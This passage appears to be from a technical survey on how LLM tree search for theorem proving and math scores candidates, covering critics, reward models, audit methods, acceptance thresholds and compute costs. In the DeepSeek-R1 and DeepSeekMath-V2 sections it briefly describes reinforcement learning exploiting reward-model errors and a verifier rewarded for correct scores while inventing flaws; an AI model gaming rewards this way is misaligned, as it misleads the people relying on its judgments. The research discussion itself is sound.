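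Search can use graded scores without training a separate reward model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) adds a reward based on Lean's results to the average of five scores from a prompted language model. These scores can reward a promising subgoal that hasn't yet led to a proof that compiles.

AlphaProof has a value network in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* notes, and *Aristotle* (2025), which describes another Olympiad-level prover, places its search in the same tradition. But Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BFS-Prover* that a game has clear winning and losing positions, while a proof attempt can continue indefinitely, so partial progress is harder to judge in a proof.

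### Ranking proofs by probability

BFS-Prover is a deliberately simple system with no value model. A 7-billion-parameter generator proposes tactics and Lean runs each one. If a tactic causes an error, that branch ends. If it completes the proof, the search stops. Any other tactic adds a node to a queue, and the program always extends the node with the highest score:

score = [ ln p(1) + … + ln p(L) ] / L^α

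Here p(i) is the probability the generator assigned to tactic i on the path, L is the number of tactics so far, and α is a constant between 0 and 1.

With α at 0, the score counts heavily against long proofs. A path of two tactics with a probability of 0.3 each scores −2.41, and a path of six tactics with a probability of 0.6 each scores −3.06. The search therefore extends the short path, even though the generator gave each of its steps a lower probability. With α at 0.5, the scores become −1.70 and −1.25, and the search extends the long path.

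The ranking works because training has shaped these probabilities. Xin and colleagues ran BFS-Prover on about 900,000 statements without proofs, trained the generator on the proofs it found, and repeated this for ten rounds. They left out theorems that a simpler version of the search could already prove, so the training examples became harder over time. A last round of training taught the generator to prefer tactics from successful proofs over tactics that had caused errors in Lean, but this raised the score on the miniF2F test set only from 70.4% to 70.8%. BFS-Prover needs no separate evaluator, but its generator still has to learn from earlier searches.

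Its successor, described in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), kept the same search but added a general reasoning model as a planner. The planner breaks a theorem into smaller subgoals, which several provers work on in parallel. The system reached 95.1% on miniF2F. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that the system scored 86.1% without the planner. The planner made the problems easier to search, but the system still had no value model, usually called a critic in theorem proving.

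Ranking by probability suits short formal tactics better than ordinary prose. *Lean-STaR* (2024) had its generator write an informal thought before each tactic. Best-first search then performed poorly, so the researchers switched to sampling attempts in parallel. The same thought can be worded in many ways, which probably made its probability a poor guide, as with Hao and colleagues' word problems.

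### Rewarding new proof states

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a Monte Carlo tree search that doesn't rate its nodes. At each expansion, the model writes the whole rest of the proof and Lean checks it. The program cuts the proof off at the first error, and the valid tactics before that point become new nodes.

Every expansion is a rollout with an exact score, but the scores can't guide the search because it ends at the first success, and every earlier expansion scores zero. The program instead gives an expansion a reward of 1 if it adds at least one new node to the tree and 0 otherwise. This directs the search towards branches that keep producing new proof states.

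New states become harder to find as a branch fills up, so old rewards are misleading. The program therefore multiplies the weight of each past reward by 0.99 each time it revisits the branch. If a branch produced new states on its first 50 visits and none on the next 50, its ordinary average would be 0.50 and its discounted average 0.38.

All the methods below used the same generator and up to 102,400 attempts per theorem:

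| Method | miniF2F theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Separate whole proofs, no tree | 60.2% |
| Tree search ordered by visit counts alone | 61.1% |
| Novelty reward, ordinary average | 60.7% |
| Novelty reward, discounted average | 62.7% |

The best version proved only about six more of the 244 theorems than separate attempts did, and the novelty reward helped only with discounting. New states don't always mean progress, since a useless step such as proving x < 9 after x < 8 also creates one. As a next step, Xin and colleagues suggest giving DeepSeek-Prover a critic to assess incomplete proofs and prune branches.

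Rollouts are more informative when the checker gives partial credit. If three completions of a half-written program pass two, five and eight of ten tests, their average score is 0.5, even though none is correct. Wei and colleagues list two code-writing systems, PG-TD and RethinkMCTS, that guide tree search by running finished programs.

### Adding a critic to the same prover

BFS-Prover, which has no critic, proved more of miniF2F than the leading provers that had one. It proved 70.8% with a limit of about 2.5 million generated tactics per theorem, compared with 68.4% for HunyuanProver with a limit of 1.9 million and 65.9% for InternLM2.5-StepProver with a limit of 4.9 million. With a limit of 76,800 tactics, BFS-Prover proved 65.0% and InternLM2.5-StepProver proved 58.5%.

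Xin and colleagues add that a critic effectively doubles the number of model calls. Total compute should much less than double, because a critic can score a state in a single pass, while writing a tactic takes one pass per token.

The comparison shows that a well-trained generator can make up for the lack of a critic. It doesn't show that critics are useless, because the generators and their training differed, and the published results include no version of BFS-Prover with a critic. Three other groups did compare a prover with and without one:

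| Prover and test set | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver, miniF2F | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver, miniF2F | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| HyperTree Proof Search, Metamath | 52.2% | 57.4% |

In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained their critic to score states near the end of a successful proof above earlier ones, and states on the successful path above their failed siblings. Their version with the critic ranked states by its scores in half the searches and by probability in the other half. With 16 searches per theorem, this mixture proved 62.5%, more than ranking by probability alone proved with 256. Some of the gain may come from combining two different rankings. But searches using the critic also found longer proofs, averaging 4.4 steps on the training problems, compared with 1.7 without it.

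*HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained a critic to predict how many steps remain in a proof. Exact numbers are hard to predict, so the critic narrows the range in stages. If six steps remain out of a possible eight, it should pick five to eight, then five to six, then six. The search proved nine more of the 244 theorems with this critic than with the score it replaced, which used only the probability of the latest tactic. BFS-Prover's score covers the whole path, so it might have narrowed the gap.

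A badly trained critic can be worse than none. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) tested a critic trained to predict 1 for nodes the search had solved and 0 for all others. On a set of problems called Equations, the search scored 63.1% with this critic, which was lower than with no critic. The labels were too pessimistic because many unsolved nodes could have been proved with more effort. With a critic trained on the search's own success estimates for those nodes, the score was 78.1%.

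A system can also combine the two signals. *LeanProgress* (2025) ranks nodes by a weighted average of log-probability (0.8) and a trained prediction of the steps remaining (0.2).

The argument over critics now matters less on miniF2F. Kripner and Straka cite a score of 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which writes proofs as text and relies heavily on Lean's feedback. They consider it an open question whether small models with tree search can compete with large general models at equal compute.

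### Changing only the evaluator

*TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that lets researchers change the evaluator without rewriting the search. Four of its eight evaluators need no neural reward model: the log-probability of the latest step, BFS-Prover's score, DeepSeek-Prover's novelty reward, and a pass-or-fail check. The other four use a reward model on the whole proof or on one step, a judge that gives ratings, or a knockout tournament between candidates.

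BFS-Prover's score is the default for formal proofs. With it, tree search raised the share of miniF2F theorems proved from 49.4% to 57.4% in Lean and from 42.2% to 65.1% in Isabelle, another proof language. But the lower figures are for a single attempt per theorem, so more attempts alone might have produced much of the gain.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran the same searches on mathematics problems using either the generator's confidence (the average log-probability of all the tokens so far) or a process reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B as the evaluator. In both cases, a majority vote among the finished solutions chose the answer. Each cell below shows the accuracy with confidence, then with the reward model.

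| Generator and search | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | 89.2% / 91.3% | 57.0% / 59.3% | 6.7% / 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Monte Carlo tree search | 90.1% / 92.0% | 61.4% / 63.0% | 7.8% / 8.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search | 98.0% / 97.5% | 86.7% / 86.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo tree search | 98.0% / 98.0% | 88.0% / 84.0% | 26.7% / 16.0% |

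The reward model added one or two points throughout with the Llama generator, but it added nothing with Qwen3-32B and may have lowered scores, although AIME results are noisy because the test has only 30 problems. The reward model was much smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Shao and colleagues had already found that a small reward model can do worse than voting when it scores a large generator's outputs.

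The reward model also shortened some searches. For Llama's beam search on MATH-500, it cut average token use from 11,900 to 8,100 and the time from 235 seconds to 151. A separate model can therefore save money overall, despite the cost of running it.

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* reports far larger differences for the same Llama generator. The table gives average accuracy across three mathematics problem sets and one programming set. Without search, Llama averaged 39.6%.

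| Method | Llama judging its own work | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 40.2% | 54.3% |
| Beam search | 42.5% | 56.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 42.1% | 56.1% |
| The paper's own tree search | 45.1% | 62.4% |

The gap is 14 points for re-ranking, which has no tree, and about the same for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. Most of the loss from self-judgment therefore seems to come from choosing the final answer, which Huang and colleagues did by vote. Although the two experiments also used different reward models and forms of self-judgment, they suggest that a score that takes little compute can be good enough for ordering nodes if a more reliable method picks the answer.

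Stronger models can both generate solutions and judge them. On four harder sets of problems, Qwen3-14B averaged 31.5% without search. When it judged its own work, re-ranking reached 38.8%, Monte Carlo tree search 41.2% and the paper's own search 45.7%. Qwen3 judged in its thinking mode, reasoning at length before each verdict, so each judgment probably took much more compute than a reward model's single pass.

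### DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025. Its developers reported that they tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search early in the project and abandoned both.

DeepSeek-R1's developers gave three reasons for dropping process reward models, according to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether a step is correct. The third reason is that large-scale reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model to keep up complicates the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes process reward models as good at re-ranking answers and useful for guiding search, but the developers judged these benefits too small to justify the extra computation during training.

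For tree search, the generator divided its answers into marked steps, and a value model guided the search through them. Both models were then trained on the answers the search found, with the intention of repeating the cycle as AlphaZero had. The value model influences every step of the search, and a good enough one proved hard to train, so the cycle didn't keep improving the generator.

Both failures are therefore mainly evidence about training a generator, where an evaluator's errors have lasting effects. A reward model might still help a search that leaves the generator unchanged. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, the developers used fixed rules for reasoning tasks, such as matching the answer or running the code, but still added neural reward models in a later stage that covered other kinds of request.

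Models trained this way can search to some extent within a single answer. On the 4, 7, 8, 8 puzzle, such a model might write 8 + 8 = 16, work out that 4, 7 and 16 can't make 24, and then try 8 ÷ 8 instead. It can't delete the failed attempt, but it can resume from an earlier point. No outside program scores any nodes. The generator's own probabilities, shaped by training on final results, determine whether it continues or changes course.

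Making successive attempts in one chain removes the need to define steps or run a second model. But the attempts can't run in parallel, and engineers have no score to inspect or adjust. The model also judges when its own answer is good enough, so it can still accept a wrong one. An external checker remains useful, as it was for o1's plans.

### What counts as separate

Some systems train a value model without using a separate network for it. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof uses one network both to propose tactics and to predict how deep the rest of the proof will be. The input is the current Lean state followed by a special token that selects the task. To estimate the depth, the program reads the probability of each possible depth in one pass and averages the depths, weighted by those probabilities. If the network gives a probability of 0.5 to a depth of two, 0.3 to three and 0.2 to six, the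 estimate is 3.1. Aristotle also uses one model for both tasks, with the same prompt apart from a task token.

Such a system still needs examples from which to learn the scores. A prompted judge doesn't, even if it is a completely different model from the generator. "Separate" can therefore refer to the weights, the model call or the training, each of which has its own cost:

| Source of the score | Second model to run | Extra call | Training examples for scoring |
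|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the step just written | No | No | No |
| Second prompt to the generator | No | Yes | No |
| Value output from the generator's weights | No | Yes, one pass | Yes |
| Prompt to a different model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate reward or value model | Yes | Yes, usually one pass | Yes |

A program can make fewer extra calls by scoring several nodes together. In Acharya and colleagues' Lean search, a prompted critic scores all the new states in one call, and the program drops any that the critic rates infeasible.

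Sharing weights between the generator and evaluator saves memory, but the evaluator may then repeat the generator's mistakes. A shared evaluator can still help. In HyperTree Proof Search, one model learned to both propose and score steps, and removing the scoring made its results worse.

### When a trained evaluator earns its cost

The easiest way to find out whether a search needs a trained evaluator is to run it without one first. *Compile to Compress* (2026) began with a tree search that chose nodes at random, trained a value model on the results, used the model to guide the next round of searches, and trained it again on what those found. The first searches provided a baseline and the initial training data.

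If an evaluator takes F units of compute to build and saves s units on each problem at the same success rate, the savings make up for building it after F/s problems. In the InternLM experiment, 16 searches with the critic proved more theorems than 256 without it, which saves about 4.6 million tactics on a theorem that uses the full budget. If building the critic took as much compute as generating 100 million tactics, the savings would make up for it after about 22 such theorems, not counting the compute needed to run the critic. Someone with only a few theorems to prove would do better to rank by probability. So would someone who expects to replace the generator soon, since the critic might then need retraining.

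A trained evaluator is most likely to help when solutions are long, rollouts rarely succeed and the checker can't usefully assess partial solutions. It is less likely to help when the generator's probabilities already rank short steps well, or when the only available reward model is much smaller than the generator.

Without a reliable check on the final answer, a trained reward model may be worth having just to choose among candidate answers, but this doesn't require tree search. In the Llama experiment, re-ranking alone with the trained reward model raised accuracy from 39.6% to 54.3%. Monte Carlo tree search added less than two percentage points more while generating over four times as many tokens.

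## Testing an evaluator and setting its acceptance rule

An evaluator's error rates depend on the generator, the problems and the amount of search, so figures from someone else's experiment may not carry over. The safest approach is to audit the evaluator on candidates from the search that will use it:

1. Run the search on problems like the ones it will face, and save all the candidates, including those it drops.
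2. Label each candidate right or wrong by a method that doesn't depend on the evaluator, such as an exact checker or expert graders.
3. Count false accepts as a share of the wrong candidates, and false rejects as a share of the right ones.
4. Compare the scores of right and wrong candidates for the same problem.
5. Choose an acceptance threshold by the cost of each kind of error, then test it on problems that played no part in the choice.

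### Collecting and labelling candidates

The candidates must come from the generator that people will use. In one test, Iyengar tried to predict how many programming issues a pool of 175 agents would solve. Forecasts based on a few of the oldest agents were far too low because later agents were much stronger. Iyengar typically used 8 to 64 labelled solutions per problem.

If the evaluator accepts few candidates, labelling a random sample of all candidates reveals little about false accepts. Labelling every accepted candidate and a sample of the rejected ones is more efficient, but the sample then needs weighting. Suppose a search accepts 50 candidates, of which 5 are wrong, and rejects 950. Graders label one in ten of the rejected candidates and find 19 right and 76 wrong, so about 190 of all the rejected candidates are right and 760 are wrong. The false accept rate is 5/765, or 0.7%, and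 the false reject rate is 190/235, or 81%. Without the weighting, the rates would appear to be 6% and 30%.

Establishing a low error rate takes many labeled candidates. If an evaluator rejects all n independent wrong candidates in a test, its true rate of false accepts could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 wrong candidates, all of them rejected. They should come from many problems, since wrong solutions to the same problem often share a mistake.

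For a search that chooses among possible next steps, the audit should also record why each step failed. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) distinguishes cases where the generator proposes no step that could lead to success from cases where it proposes one but the evaluator passes over it. A better evaluator can fix only the second problem.

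### Ranking accuracy, area under the curve and calibration

This table uses invented scores for eight solutions to two problems:

| Problem (invented) | Scores of right solutions | Scores of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution, in which the right one scores higher. The evaluator correctly ranks two of three pairs within the easy problem and two of three within the hard problem, so its ranking accuracy is 67%.

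The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, usually pools all the problems. The curve shows how the true accept rate and the false accept rate rise together as the threshold falls. An AUC of 1 means that every right solution scores above every wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUC equals the ranking accuracy over all pairs, including pairs from different problems. Here the evaluator ranks 13 of those 16 pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.81.

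The pooled figure is higher because solutions to the easy problem tend to score higher, whether right or wrong. That doesn't help a search choose among solutions to one problem. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar measured an AUC of 0.79 pooled across all issues but 0.75 within individual issues. The pooled figure is still useful for judging a threshold that applies to every problem.

Calibration is how closely the scores match actual success rates. The four highest scores in the table average 0.75, and three of those four solutions are right. The four lowest average 0.35, and one of those four is right. The scores are fairly well calibrated, although eight solutions are far too few for a real test. Halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged but make the calibration much worse.

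The Brier score measures calibration and the separation of right from wrong together. It is the average of

(score − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The table's scores give 0.18. Halving them gives 0.25, no better than scoring every solution 0.5.

A search that stops once a score is high enough depends on calibration. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small evaluator that scores all the sampled solutions together. On problems from the AIME contest, its Brier score was about half that of a similar evaluator that scored each solution alone. It also chose better answers. On AMC12, an easier American contest, its accuracy was 58.7% when choosing among 64 solutions, compared with 55.2% for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

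The new evaluator also had more information, so this doesn't show that calibration alone improved the choices. Kim and colleagues did check the calibration of the chosen answers separately, which is useful because the highest of many scores tends to be too high.

### Setting a threshold by the cost of errors

The same invented scores show how the costs determine the threshold:

| Accept scores of at least | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Total cost if a false accept costs 3 and a false reject costs 1 | Total cost if a false accept costs 1 and a false reject costs 3 |
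|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The strict threshold is best when false accepts do more harm than false rejects, and the lenient one is best when false rejects do more harm. If both are equally harmful, all three thresholds tie. The same search may therefore need a lenient threshold for pruning and a strict one for submitting an answer.

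The number of attempts also matters, because rejecting a right answer does less harm when another is likely to follow. For the software agent on SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar's planning method used no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. On issues not used for planning, the method came within 0.33 percentage points of the best thresholds in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short of them.

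Another approach is to limit false accepts and measure what share of right answers the evaluator still accepts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) did this on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time. With thresholds that accepted 1% of wrong answers, the reward models accepted only 2–15% of right ones.

Even a 1% limit can be too loose for hard problems, which have a lower precision ceiling. On the hard subset of MATH500, the generator's average success rate was 13%. With the 1% limit and up to two attempts per problem on average, the Qwen reward model accepted correct answers on 3.5% of problems and wrong answers on 1.5%. A weaker model, InternLM2 Reward, accepted correct answers on 0.5% and wrong answers on 2.1%, so about four in five of its accepted answers were wrong.

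No acceptance threshold works if the evaluator's scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. On the hardest questions in the science test GPQA, Bae measured AUCs of 0.44 to 0.52 for nine reward models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### What step-error benchmarks measure

Because an audit takes time, readers may be tempted to rely on a published benchmark instead. One of the best known is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The evaluator must find the first wrong step in each solution, or report that every step is correct.

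The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

E is the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator locates the error, and C is the share of sound solutions that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so if E is 60% and C is 90%, F1 is 72%. An evaluator that passes every solution has an F1 of zero because its E is zero.

This differs from measuring false accepts. An evaluator that rejects a flawed solution but blames the wrong step gets no credit, although it would have kept the search from submitting that solution. ProcessBench also counts a solution as flawed if it reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Experts found wrong steps in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to GSM8K's school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems. If only the final answer matters, rejecting these solutions is a false reject.

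Three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise labeled each solution, with a reference solution to consult. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined them. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The remaining test set may therefore contain fewer ambiguous steps than a real search would produce.

Other benchmarks classify errors in more detail. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), PRMBench labels the specific types of errors that a language model inserted into solutions and people then checked. These errors may differ from the ones a generator makes on its own.

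ProcessBench scores also depend on how researchers convert a model's output into a verdict. For some reward models, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the benchmark's own MATH subset. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that, for models that derive their scores from token probabilities, scoring a step using only its own tokens gave a higher F1 for every method than using all the tokens up to that point.

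The evidence that ProcessBench scores predict gains in search is weak. The Qwen team's filtered labels clearly improved error-finding but hardly changed re-ranking. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the Qwen reward model had the best overall ProcessBench score, but the paper's model was slightly better at re-ranking on MATH500. The paper's model also scored highest on ProcessBench's MATH subset, so the benchmark may be more informative when its problems resemble those in the search.

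In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, tree search guided by the Qwen reward model also did not significantly outperform re-ranking. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best search method depends on the generator, the reward model and the difficulty of the problems, which a single benchmark score can't fully capture. A high ProcessBench score is a reason to try an evaluator in the actual search, but the results of that trial should determine whether to use it.

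### How the Nemotron olympiad system accepts a proof

A system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows how an audit can lead to a very strict acceptance rule. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a search that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

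The system uses three checkpoints, or trained versions, of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. One is the general release, one had further training on worked examples, and one had further reinforcement learning. The search runs as follows:

1. The three checkpoints write 384 proofs between them.
2. The two specially trained checkpoints each judge every proof eight times. A judgment is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error.
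3. If all 16 judgments of a proof are 1, the system accepts it, and the search ends after that round.
4. Otherwise, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs and has the checkpoints revise them using the judges' criticisms. It then judges the revisions in the same way, for at most eight rounds in total.

To test this rule, Moshkov and colleagues audited 300 proofs from 30 practice problems. They audited all 25 that the rule had accepted and 275 others from across the range of scores. The published error rates imply that 123 of the proofs were right and 177 were wrong, which gives the counts in the last two columns.

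| Judges | Approvals needed | False accepts | False rejects | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 95 | 56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 44 | 22 |
| Worked examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 38 | 8 |
| Both trained checkpoints | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 23 | 2 |
| Both trained checkpoints | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 50 | 30 |
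| Both trained checkpoints | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 85 | 45 |

Lowering the number of required approvals from 16 to 14 adds 27 correct proofs but also 28 incorrect ones, so the share of accepted proofs that are correct falls from 92% to about 63%. These figures can be used to compare rules on the same proofs, but not to estimate error rates for the whole search, because the sample contained unusually many hard, high-scoring proofs.

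Requiring unanimity rejects many correct proofs because a single objection is enough. If each judgment approved a correct proof 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 16 would approve it 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the time, which matches the measured 18.7%. But under the same assumption, 79% of correct proofs would get at least 14 approvals, and only 41% did. The mistaken objections therefore seem to be concentrated on some correct proofs rather than scattered at random.

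The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. The checkpoint trained on worked examples accepted eight wrong proofs. Adding eight judgments from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint eliminated six of those proofs, while adding the same number from the general release eliminated only two. A unanimity rule rejects a proof if any judge finds an error, whereas the majority votes among prompted judges can reinforce a shared mistake.

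### What happens to a rejected proof

Moshkov and colleagues preferred the strict rule because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one usually only delays it. Once the search ends, the system can still choose another proof it accepted in the same round, but it won't write any more. A wrongly rejected proof keeps its high average score, so the system is likely to revise it in the next round. If the system never accepts a proof, it submits its highest-ranked one.

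This fallback added 21 points on the practice problems. The full system accepted proofs for 25 of the 30 problems, which earned 167 points, and its best rejected proofs for the other five earned 21 of a possible 35.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers tried discarding low-ranked proofs early, using three judgments per proof instead of 64 and revising only the top 32 proofs. To measure false prunes, they took problems that the standard system had solved after at least one revision and traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. The filter would have dropped that draft for 44% of the problems. Human graders checked the 14 accepted proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct, so the team didn't use the filter.

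### Errors that every judge shared

Two of the 25 accepted proofs in the audit were wrong. One had a small formal flaw and scored 6 out of 7. The other scored 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its answer. Each of the three checkpoints had given each proof eight perfect judgments, so no rule based on those 24 judgments could have rejected either proof without also rejecting every correct proof that received 24 perfect judgments.

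The audit's reference labels also came from language models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each proof from 0 to 7 without an official solution. If their scores differed by more than two points, they graded again after reading one another's assessments. The lowest score counted, and a proof was labeled "right" only if that score was 7. The procedure is strict, but it can't catch a mistake that all three models miss.

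Such mistakes appeared at the olympiad. The system's own judges and the three-model jury both valued its proofs at roughly 32 points, while the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both groups of models gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each. The system's strict rule still avoided a false accept, because its judges had not accepted either proof unanimously and it was still searching when time ran out.

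The jury shared errors with the judges it was supposed to check, so the actual false accept rate may be higher than 1.1%. Even without that problem, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0 to 2.7%. Human experts could check this rate, the most important figure, by grading all 25 accepted proofs, which would take relatively little work.

### Checking the criticisms in DeepSeekMath-V2

The Nemotron search follows an earlier design by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a verifier that lists a proof's flaws and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Human experts scored the first training proofs, and the verifier earned a reward of

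1 − |its score − the expert's score|

Under this formula, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Invented flaws are harmful in a search that uses criticisms to revise proofs, because the generator may change a sound step to fix them.

To close the loophole, the team trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified its score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its proof scores did not change. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the training reward, some of the gain could be over-optimization.

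The meta-verifier also helped label new proofs. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring assessments, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

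DeepSeekMath-V2 searches until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Its judgments all come from one model, unlike Nemotron's, and that model also writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues found that a generator without special training tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the generator for assessing its proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones.

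Human experts graded the final proofs, which makes this a stronger test of the whole system than Nemotron's model-labelled audit. DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, and all 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. Only four problems were not fully solved, so the results provide little evidence about how often a wrong proof would pass every check.

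### Re-tuning for a new generator

A threshold that works for one generator may be too lenient for another. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from two generators, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. If the generator made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time.

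Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. With these thresholds, only nine of the 19 reward models passed more of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's, about what chance would produce. The stronger generator's answers had generally scored higher, whether right or wrong, so the old threshold was easier for them to pass.

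Suppose a threshold of 0.70 passes 90% of the old generator's right answers, and all the new generator's scores are 0.10 higher. Raising the threshold to 0.80 restores the old error rates. Without labels for the new generator's answers, the extra answers accepted at 0.70 could look like a real improvement.

Fixed test suites have no threshold to adjust. When a stronger generator's wrong programs pass more often, the remedy is to write better tests.

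## Dividing compute and combining evaluators

A search that spends more on scoring has less left for generating. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the two costs separately, along with the cost of any exact checks. They approximate the total for one problem as

total = 2 × P(generator) × T(generator) + 2 × P(evaluator) × T(evaluator) + cost of checks

where P is the number of parameters in a model and T is the number of tokens it processes. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. An 8-billion-parameter generator that writes 500 tokens therefore performs about 8 trillion operations. Elapsed time needs its own entry, since a slow test delays the search even if it uses little computation.

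### One budget for four evaluators

Suppose a generator solves a problem 10% of the time, and writing one solution costs 1 unit. The evaluator costs c units per solution. Each solution it accepts goes to an exact final check, such as an expert's review, which costs K units. If the solution fails, the search continues. The average cost of solving a problem is then

cost per solved problem = (1 + c + K × s) / a

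where, as in the success formula, a is the chance that a solution is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the evaluator accepts it at all. The search needs 1/a attempts on average. Each attempt costs 1 unit for generation, c for evaluation and, on average, K × s for final checks.

The table uses invented rates and a final check that uses 100 units. The checker runs a few quick tests. The trained model is a fifth of the generator's size and reads each solution once. The written judgment comes from a model of the generator's size and is twice as long as the solution. The environment run is a long job.

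| Evaluator | Cost per solution | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Generation | Evaluation | Final checks | Total per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker with few tests | 0.01 | 100% | 20% | 10 | 0.1 | 280 | 290 |
| Trained model | 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 11 | 2 | 200 | 213 |
| Written judgment | 2 | 90% | 5% | 11 | 22 | 150 | 183 |
| Environment run | 9 | 95% | 1% | 11 | 95 | 109 | 215 |

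Although the checker uses the fewest units per node, it uses the most per solved problem because it sends the expert almost three solutions for every correct one. A budget of 10,000 units would be enough to solve about 34 problems with the checker and 55 with written judgments.

The best choice depends on how many units the final check takes. If it takes none, the checker uses the fewest units per solved problem, 10. If it takes 10 units, the trained model uses the fewest, 33, and if it takes 1,000, the environment run uses the fewest, 1,200. Better tests would also change the order. If the checker accepted no wrong solutions, it would use only 110 units per solved problem with the 100-unit check, fewer than any of the others.

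These figures are for finished solutions. A tree search also scores steps that it later drops, so a compute-heavy evaluator uses up the budget sooner.

### More solutions or more judgments

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on more solutions or on written judgments of fewer solutions. If the generator writes S solutions and the evaluator judges each one V times, the cost is

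cost = S × (1 + λ × V)

where λ is the length of a judgment divided by the length of a solution. Their fine-tuned evaluators could write twice as many tokens as the generator, so λ was 2. Judging a solution 32 times therefore cost 64 times as much as writing it.

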